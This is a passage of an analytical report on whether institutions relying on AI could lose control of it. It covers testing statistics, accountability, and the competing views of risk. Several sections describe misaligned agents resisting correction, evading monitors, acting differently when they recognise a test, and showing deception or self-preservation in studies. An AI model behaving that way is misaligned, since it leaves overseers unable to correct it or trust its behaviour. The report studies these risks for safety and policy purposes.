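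This method addresses the worry about inattentive reviewers better than hiring more of them would, because the caseworker doesn't see the model's answer and so can't copy it. But she must still know how to decide a claim, so the agency has to preserve that skill, even though it was saving money by letting it go. The method also works only if there is a right answer to find. A caseworker can find one within the hour by applying eligibility law, whereas a ministry that lets AI plan its energy policy might wait 15 years to learn whether the plan was good.

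Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work as machines take over other tasks. They compare this with factory work, much of which already consists of monitoring automated lines and responding to breakdowns. If they are right, people would keep some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose, because institutions would still depend on human labour. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that organisations will always be tempted to remove people from the gaps between systems and let AI handle larger tasks alone, but they expect the resulting errors to discourage this.

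People who can overrule an AI system but never have grounds to do so have little more than formal authority over it. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is nearly true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also improves the team. In chess, teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone, but by about 2013 the human had stopped adding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which matters in few other jobs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI.

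### How fast institutions are adopting AI

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%. On the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the survey by the consultant Kent Applied. That month, an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, which broke the series again, as *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains. The latest figure, for the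 two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0%.

Between those two dates, use grew by about eight percentage points a year. If it continued at that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI by the end of 2029, seven years after the launch of ChatGPT. But a shop that asked a chatbot for one slogan counts as a user, and Narayanan and Kapoor insist on measuring how intensively people use AI. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

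More recent evidence on how heavily firms use AI still supports this argument. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The Census Bureau got a similar result from a much larger sample in the winter of 2025–26. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed the size of their workforce in the previous six months. Firms that have not cut staff probably still employ the people who could take the work back from AI.

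Estimates of how many firms use AI vary with the method. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) estimates that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product as of September 2026. That figure seems to come from the payment records of Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may be unusually keen on new software.

The differences between sectors and sizes of firm fit the prediction less well. Mistakes in health care can kill, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the last survey before the wording changed, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. Within the sector, Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Large organisations have the most procedures to change, yet they use AI more than small ones. Averaged over six surveys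 to early October, Willison's figures show that AI was used by 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50.

None of these surveys separates clinics that use AI to write appointment reminders from clinics that use it to diagnose cancer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that risk may vary more between tasks in one field than between fields. Their forecast is about dangerous tasks, and sector totals don't count those separately, so neither the health care figure nor low overall use shows whether the forecast is right.

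The most direct challenge to this argument comes from *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment. It concludes that AI is becoming essential to managing the American power grid, transport safety and communications networks faster than operators can put safeguards in place. Pendleton and his colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet, which created security problems they still struggle with. They also expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. If they are right, AI has been adopted quickly in the kind of work where Narayanan and Kapoor predicted adoption would be slow.

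Employees can also start using AI before their institution officially adopts it. Suppose a caseworker pastes a claimant's medical letter into a chatbot on her phone and asks whether it meets the disability rules. The agency has signed no contract and run no pilot, so none of the filters has been applied. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, warns organisations that delay redesigning their procedures that "the tools arrive anyway". Narayanan and Kapoor describe something similar among the public, who ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules because governments have been slow to offer such a service. In these cases institutional caution can increase unsupervised AI use.

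Even where adoption is slow, the delay may have nothing to do with safety. An agency could spend four years on budget approvals and a legal dispute with a losing bidder, then start using the model without testing it on any new claims. The amount of testing adopters do has to be measured separately from the speed of adoption.

### From filters to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on what governments must do. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but argued that its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. In their reply (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

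Kapoor and Narayanan think such measures would be costly and would fail. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the techniques for building AI are widely known. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a ban would have to grow ever stricter to keep working. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies issued patches faster, tested their products automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same effort extended to hospitals, schools and power grids.

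The reply concedes that attackers can use AI without waiting for slow organisational adoption, so the argument from diffusion offers no protection against misuse. It also concedes that governments have done little to build resilience. It calls the policy record "underwhelming" and describes an American state weakened by decades of accumulated vetoes and procedure. The second concession matters more for passive loss of control, because the 2025 essay counted on regulators to act where markets did not. A state too weak to fund early warning systems may also be too weak to audit its own benefits agency.

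*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published in November to launch a research organisation, shifts the emphasis again. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They now criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions as they are, as well as those who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle. If AI speeds up drug discovery, they say, clinical trials will still take years, and the next question is how to make trials faster.

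That ambition is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument. A clinical trial delays a drug but also shows whether it works, and the 2025 essay treated such delays as protection. Reformers would have to remove the delay while keeping the test. Neely, who favours redesign, acknowledges that organisations moving fast often break controls they later wish they had kept. Pendleton and colleagues argue that safeguards in infrastructure must be put in place now, before fixing problems or going back becomes prohibitively expensive.

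### Resistance and lock-in

Jedlička, who complains that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, describes several ways the public, and not only managers and regulators, could change the outcome. People respond to what they believe AI will do, sometimes before it does anything, just as a rumour of insolvency can cause a run on a healthy bank. Screenwriters bargained and went on strike over AI in 2023. Workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, unlike many whom earlier machines displaced, and may be better placed to organise. A uniform global loss of influence also looks less likely because the EU regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls its deployment.

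Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before AI reaches the threshold people fear. But resistance can fail. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, had little lasting effect. Early choices can also lock a society in, as when an 1846 law settled the track width of Britain's railways. Jedlička imagines that workers and firms whose income depends on AI could form a political bloc to defend it. Jedlička also accepts that people could lose control permanently, even while coexisting peacefully with AI.

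To resist, people also have to know that something is happening to them. The screenwriters knew what they stood to lose, but someone who applies for benefits on paper and gets a refusal letter may never learn that a model rejected the claim, or that thousands of others received the same letter.

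## The views that misaligned systems or unaccountable people are the main danger

Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how far institutions will come to rely on AI. Other researchers care more about whether the systems pursue the goals people intended. Their main worry about institutions that stop checking AI is that such institutions would trust a misaligned system and give it access. Some lawyers and social scientists doubt that machines gain control at all. They think control passes to the companies that sell AI and the managers who buy it, and that both then avoid the blame when it goes wrong.

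### How careless adoption helps a misaligned system

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues name three conditions for an active loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has, or can get, the opportunity.

Developers shape a system's capabilities and propensities, but the institutions that use it shape much of its deployment environment. Bengio and colleagues divide this environment into criticality (the importance of the processes the system is involved in), access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what it is allowed to do). At first, the benefits agency's model can only answer "approve" or "refuse". A few years later, the supplier replaces it with an AI agent that can carry out tasks on its own. The agency connects the agent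 to tax records, then lets it update claimants' files, and finally lets it release payments without a clerk's confirmation, because the clerk never found anything wrong. Each change saves time, and none looks like giving up control. But if the agent turned out to be misaligned, it could now stop a country's benefit payments or alter the files that auditors rely on.

Over-reliance would be far less dangerous if systems reliably did what people intended. A model whose goal was to pay everyone who qualified would have a reason to report that it was refusing a suspicious number of poor people who applied on paper, even if all 20 reviewers had stopped reading the files. People who hold this view therefore put more effort into aligning AI than into keeping reviewers vigilant.

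In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned a similar idea into a score. They rated 13 AI models for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three ratings. A model with no misaligned motives would score zero however capable it was. They also ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure each time a model completed a harmful task without a monitor noticing. The correlation between the models' overall scores and their average failure rates was 0.84, but it was 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios.

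GPT-5.2 failed less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro, which supports the claim that capability alone does not determine the danger. But Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the same motives and abilities they had rated, which probably raised the correlation. All three of their factors describe the model, not the institution using it, so their study can't show how much careless adoption adds to the risk.

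Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction, according to Bengio and colleagues. Their own judgment in February 2026 was that current systems posed no immediate risk of it. They made that judgment before AI agents carried out the break-ins at other companies that O'Keefe and Winter (2026) describe in *Suspicious Minds*.

Even perfect alignment would leave some danger. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability, access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. Misalignment could be the trigger, but so could an ordinary malfunction in a system with good goals. They expect society to reach this state unless it manages the pressure to adopt AI, and think society would then be highly unlikely to avoid a threat forever.

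They attach no probabilities to this. If the chance of a trigger were 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. But if engineers halved the annual chance every year, the cumulative chance would never reach 4%. The conclusion depends on how quickly such failures become rarer. In the meantime, giving each system only the access it needs (the principle of least privilege) can limit the damage, whether or not the system is misaligned.

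Careless oversight could also make systems misaligned. Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of their answers. The agency's hurried reviewers might give the highest ratings to short, confident summaries that let them close a file quickly. If the supplier retrained the model on those ratings, the model would learn to leave out doubts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of this effect when the people giving the ratings have become worse at judging. It also rejects the idea that alignment will make human oversight unnecessary, because that assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. If the paper is right, alignment depends partly on the institutional habits that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

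### Why obedience might not be enough

People who fear gradual disempowerment reply that obedient systems can still serve institutions that no longer need people. If the finance ministry ordered the benefits agency to cut spending by a tenth, an obedient model could find the claimants least likely to complain and refuse them benefits, and too few caseworkers would be left to resist.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a similar problem as a dilemma about AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. Aligning such an AI could reduce the risk that it takes over but increase the risk that its owners do. If the AI's final goals matched human goals, it would have no reason to disempower people. But if a small group controlled the AI, aligning it would give them far more power than any technology offers today.

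Obedient systems can also do harm that none of their owners want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment does not generally "compose", meaning that individually aligned systems can still behave badly as a group. For example, the agency's model might suspend payments to anyone without a confirmed address, while a city's housing model ends a tenancy when the rent is two months late. A tenant whose benefit payment is delayed could then fall behind on her rent, lose her flat, and lose her benefits because she has no address. Both models would have followed their instructions, and an auditor who examined either one alone would find nothing wrong.

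Stronger laws may not solve this without further work on alignment. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical treatment of cooperation between people and AI, finds that an AI's self-interest protects people only while its dependence on them, plus its losses in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 5% of all resources, and the AI would lose 3% without their work and another 4% in a conflict. Since 3 + 4 is more than 5, the AI does better by leaving people their share. If machines take over most of the work and the 3% falls to 0.5%, the sum is only 4.5%, and the AI's self-interest no longer protects people.

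After people had lost their leverage, a law could still bind the AI, but something else would have to enforce it. According to the paper, the enforcer would be either another AI, which would have to care about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. This supports the view that alignment comes first, at least for AI much more powerful than humans. A benefits agency in a country with working courts is far from that situation.

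The two sides often mean different things by "alignment". An AI that cared about everyone's interests might object to the finance ministry's order, but one aligned only with its owner would carry it out. Only the first kind fully addresses the worry about disempowerment, and a ministry that wants to cut spending has little reason to buy it.

### Who escapes the blame

Concern about accountability is older than modern AI. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone responsible for harm caused by computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the same barriers to machine learning.

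Nissenbaum called one barrier the problem of "many hands". At the benefits agency, caseworkers made the original decisions, engineers trained a model on them, a purchasing officer signed the contract and a minister set the budget, so nobody caused the wrongful refusals alone. A second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a normal part of software, which lets the supplier describe the refusals as bad luck instead of negligence. People also blame the computer, as when an official tells a claimant that "the system" turned her down. Finally, companies can own software without being liable for what it does. The supplier might keep all rights to the model while its contract makes the agency responsible for every decision.

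The supplier chooses the training data and managers choose how many reviewers to keep, so no machine is taking control from people here. The supplier and managers may have more control over claimants than the old caseworkers did. Talk of humans losing control of AI can help them by making a purchasing decision sound like something nobody chose.

Control can also move within a government. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* argues that AI tools in national security shift power from agency lawyers to engineers. According to a Lawfare review of the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box*, government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train such systems, especially when private contractors do the training.

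When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the worker nearest to it, even when that worker had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person who takes the blame protects the technology instead.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which was still full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known about clogged equipment for weeks and kept the reactor running.

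Elish sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the employee. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and Uber had disabled the car's original automatic braking.

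Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. The benefits agency falls between these cases. Its error would also emerge slowly, but each refusal carries the name of a reviewer who had the payslips and could have read them.

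Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes a case in which nobody seems to have taken full responsibility. In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after a facial recognition program matched her to the suspect. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The software company said that trained officers had to corroborate any match independently. Police in West Fargo admitted "a few errors", including relying on another agency's AI tools, but did not apologise to her. Vagle argues that AI can become an "accountability sink" for police, who can point to their good-faith use of a tool that nobody outside the company can examine.

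As Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, the law does not automatically excuse courts and agencies that use AI from defending the reasoning behind their decisions, though AI can make that reasoning harder to defend.

### Answerable but unable to correct

Making somebody responsible does not guarantee that anyone can correct the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it makes no sense to blame people for an accident they could not control. A legislature can make someone liable anyway, but liability does not give that person the ability to find the fault. Vagle concedes that the West Fargo police probably could not have fixed the facial recognition program even if they had wanted to. O'Keefe and Winter want developers not to make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Their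 position implies that accountability requires systems that people can inspect, as well as people who can be held liable.

Liability could work well at the benefits agency. If the supplier had to compensate everyone its model wrongly refused, it would owe 24 times its annual fee, so it would have a strong reason to pay for random audits. If the model planned energy policy, a court might order the supplier to pay for a bad plan without anyone knowing how to make a better one. The supplier might then refuse to sell the model, which would preserve human control by preventing adoption. But liability that arrives ten years late has less effect, because the agency would still need the model while it trained new caseworkers.

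Much of the disagreement between the four views comes from different answers to five factual questions. Where proponents have not answered a question directly, the table gives the answer their argument implies.

| Question | Ordinary adoption can end control | Institutions will keep control | Misaligned systems are the main danger | Unaccountable people are the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
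| Can institutions test enough? | Not for rare or new cases | Usually, and they adopt slowly where they cannot | Not if a system behaves differently in tests | More than they do, but suppliers and managers have little reason to pay for it |
| Do people keep checking? | Less and less as they come to trust the system | Not every decision, but audits and monitoring can do the job | Too little to catch a system that hides what it is doing | Often only on paper, with the checker there to take the blame |
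| Do institutions correct errors? | Too slowly to stop them spreading | Yes, under pressure from customers, courts and regulators, but less well when harm is hard to trace | They can correct ordinary errors, but a misaligned system might resist | Only when somebody with power has to pay for them |
| Do failures stay local? | No, because institutions copy and depend on one another | Mostly, because AI spreads slowly | Not if the system has wide access and permissions | Not if many institutions share a supplier that nobody holds liable |
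| Can institutions undo their reliance? | Eventually not, once skills and alternatives have gone | Yes, if they keep people who can do the work | Yes, unless a system works against them | Yes, but the people in charge may prefer not to |

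## What testing can show about a learned system

People who cannot read a learned system's parameters can still test it on examples and count its mistakes, which works well for common mistakes. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers get 2% of claims wrong, and the agency wants to know whether a new model would do better. It picks 1,000 recent claims at random, and its most careful caseworker spends 100 working days deciding them. The model gets ten of them wrong. Its true error rate may be higher than 1%, but the agency can be 95% confident that it is below about 1.7%, which is still lower than the caseworkers' 2%.

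Rare mistakes take far more testing, and they can matter more than common ones if a single mistake stops a whole country's payments.

### The rule of three

The supplier now offers an improved model, and it gets all 1,000 claims right. A model that makes one mistake per 1,000 claims on average would have a 37% chance of getting the same result, so the agency could be wrong to conclude that the new model is close to perfect.

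To find out how bad the model could be, let *p* be the chance that it gets any one claim wrong. The chance that it gets *n* claims right in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give the model less than a 5% chance of passing. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* representative tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

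After 1,000 tests without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong decisions in a year with a million claims. The real number may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 3,000. The table shows what stricter bounds would cost the agency if it paid caseworkers $60,000 a year and each checked ten claims a day.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Caseworker-years | Cost of checking |
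|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.14 | $8,000 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.4 | $82,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 136 | $8.2 million |
| More than 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 13,600 | $820 million |

The test in the third row costs more than the $5 million the supplier charges for the model. If the checkers find one mistake, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the agency must check about 474,000 claims to support the same conclusion.

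Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, expressed the same limit as the chance that a program will keep working. If someone who starts with no opinion about a program watches it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). It therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, a model that has decided 1,000 claims correctly has about one chance in 1,000 of getting the next million all right. An engineer can be more confident than that only by having good reasons to start out more confident.

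The rule also assumes that the checker recognises every mistake. If the caseworker notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If nobody knows what share she notices, the rule gives no bound.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone worried about AI in benefits offices. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

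Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure in software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait was about 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults as testing finds them does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, programmers removed six bugs from a program. It failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. Extrapolating the trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but that the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years to show up. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data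 on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a program normally receives one input a month and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they can test it to the aviation standard in 16 days. A benefits model can likewise process test claims much faster than real ones arrive. But someone also has to check each answer, which often takes far longer than producing it. The agency's model might decide 300,000 test claims in an afternoon, but 136 caseworkers would need a year to check them.

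By the time Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), cheap computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubts were now about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the method of judging the system's answers was trustworthy. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on how dependable anyone can show a system to be. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The designers of a proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a standard 100 times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

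In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. But reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers at avoiding them.

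### Why an update reopens the question

A test result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini worried that even changing a few lines to fix a known fault might introduce a worse one. They saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except by running the program for a long time again.

Retraining a learned system can change decisions the supplier did not mean to change. The supplier might add 5,000 paper applications to the training data so that the model stops refusing poor people who apply on paper. Training then adjusts parameters that also affect decisions about disability, rent and childcare, and nobody can tell from the parameters which of those decisions have changed. If the supplier retrains the model every year, last year's 300,000 error-free tests do not establish this year's error rate.

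The agency still has 300,000 claims with correct answers. Running the new model on them would cost almost nothing and catch many new mistakes. But the answers go out of date whenever parliament changes the eligibility rules. And if the supplier learns which claims the model got wrong, it can train the next version on them. A perfect score would then be weak evidence of how well the model handles other claims.

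### What learning makes harder

Engineers have never relied on testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini list other reasons to trust a product, including a simple design, small changes from a proven design, and a maker's good record. They thought these reasons were weaker for software than for bridges, and most are weaker still for learned systems. These systems have complex designs, and engineers can rarely verify that retraining has made only a small change. A good record also helps less than people assume. If a supplier has succeeded with all eight previous customers and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past successes, gives the ninth a 90% chance of success.

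The rule of three holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones, so it can fail under distribution shift. Only five of the 10,000 old claims in the agency's first test came from poor people who applied on paper. Even if the model had got all five right, its true error rate for such people could have been as high as 45%. Suppose a later model is wrong about 60% of their claims and 0.1% of all others. While they make up 0.05% of applicants, its overall error rate is 0.13%. If a post office campaign raises their share to 2%, the overall rate rises to 1.3%, even though the model has not changed.

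The agency could guard against this by testing 300 claims from paper applicants, which would be enough to show an error rate below 1% for that group. It could do the same for widows, farmers or people who have just moved house. But it has to think of each group in advance, and it cannot sample kinds of claims that do not exist yet.

Two models with identical test scores can behave differently in use. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, called this underspecification, because the training data do not specify which of many equally good models will result. They trained several copies of a system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random choices made during training. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their performance varied on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.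 In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported a related problem in models that make predictions about individuals. When they retrained a model on slightly different samples of the same data, its decisions about some people changed so often that they were effectively arbitrary.

For the agency, underspecification means that a score of 97% doesn't identify which model it has bought. One version may weigh income and another the type of form, and next year's retraining could swap one for the other without changing the score. Cooper and colleagues also suggested a partial remedy in which many versions are trained and abstain when they disagree. The agency could send the claims they disagree on to a caseworker, but it would still miss any mistake that all the versions had learned from the same data.

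Unlike these examples, many tasks that institutions now give to AI have no right answer. If an AI agent writes letters explaining why the agency refused a claim, three caseworkers may disagree about whether a letter is misleading. A ministry that follows an AI system's energy plan can't see how the alternatives would have turned out. Testers can ask experts to grade the output, but the graders' mistakes limit what the test can show. If the experts miss a subtle flaw every time, collecting more of their approvals won't reveal it.

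### Tests for dangerous behaviour

Tests of whether AI models might escape human control have all these problems and some others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Some studies covered more than one property, so three researchers independently rated 25 combinations of study and property for construct validity (whether the test measures the property it is supposed to), content validity (whether it covers the whole property) and external validity. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

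The review rated construct validity as reasonable in seven of the 25 studies and content validity as reasonable in one. None had high external validity, usually because the researchers had put the models in artificial situations, often with strong hints about what to do. The review concludes that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a judgment about the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. It also warns that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a model would copy itself onto outside computers would have to give it the chance to do so.

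This review supports neither complacency nor alarm. It draws on influential studies, which probably report more striking positive results than a random sample would, and the evidence was still weak. But the studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, and such evidence dates quickly. The review found more evidence against than for situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, however, found that models were making that distinction more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rule of three gives no bound on its behaviour in real use, however many tests it passes.

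An agency testing an ordinary claims model is in a better position than these researchers because it can use real claims and look for wrong answers without having to establish why the model gave them.

### Evidence that a single test cannot give

#### Shadow running

In shadow running, a model processes real cases while people keep making the decisions, and nobody acts on the model's output. Developers of driverless cars have done something similar with trained drivers at the wheel. When the driver takes over, engineers later work out what the car would have done.

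Shadow running would suit the benefits agency very well because the cases are current and caseworkers already produce the answers as part of their normal work. With a million claims a year, the agency could compare 300,000 decisions in under four months without paying for the 136 extra caseworker-years. It would still have to investigate disagreements. If caseworkers are wrong about 2% of the time, even a perfect model would disagree with them on about 6,000 of those claims. Rechecking these would take one person nearly three years, or ten people about three and a half months.

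The agency can use shadow running only while it still employs its 455 caseworkers. By the time the supplier delivers a retrained model two years later, most of them may have left, and the agency would then be unable to run its cheapest good test. Shadow running also can't show how claimants would respond to the model, for instance whether they would learn which phrases get a claim approved.

#### Staged release

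Staged release lets a system act on a few real cases, then on more as its record improves. After 1,000 claims without a mistake, the bound on the error rate is 0.3%, so the next 10,000 should contain no more than about 30 mistakes. If those 10,000 contain none, the bound falls to about 0.03%, and the next 100,000 should again contain no more than about 30. The agency can therefore expand the release tenfold at each step without increasing the number of people it might harm, as long as it checks each batch before moving on.

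Driverless taxis are the best example of how much testing can show. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure their safety until a great many were on the roads. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The company counts about three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes than with human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

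This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, but it is weaker for some places and kinds of crash. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the independent result, though Waymo's own count of injury crashes shows a large reduction there too. At the average American rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a meaningful comparison. The cars also drove these miles on a succession of software releases, which Waymo approves one at a time.

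Unlike crashes, wrongful refusals are not obvious when they happen, so an agency that expanded in stages but waited for complaints would learn much less from each stage.

#### Forecasting rare failures

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of failures that have not yet happened. It estimates the probability of a particular kind of bad answer to each test request, and finds that the highest probability in a set of requests rises predictably as the set grows.

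Suppose the riskiest of ten requests has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a bad answer, the riskiest of 100 has a chance of one in ten million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will have a one-in-ten chance. The testers can warn the agency to expect some bad answers within a few months, even though they have not seen any. Jones and colleagues made successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, including for answers that helped with dangerous chemistry.

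That improves on the rule of three, which uses only the number of failures. But testers have to specify the bad behaviour first, and the requests in use have to resemble the ones in the test. The method would not have found the paper applicants unless somebody had thought to look for them.

#### A second model

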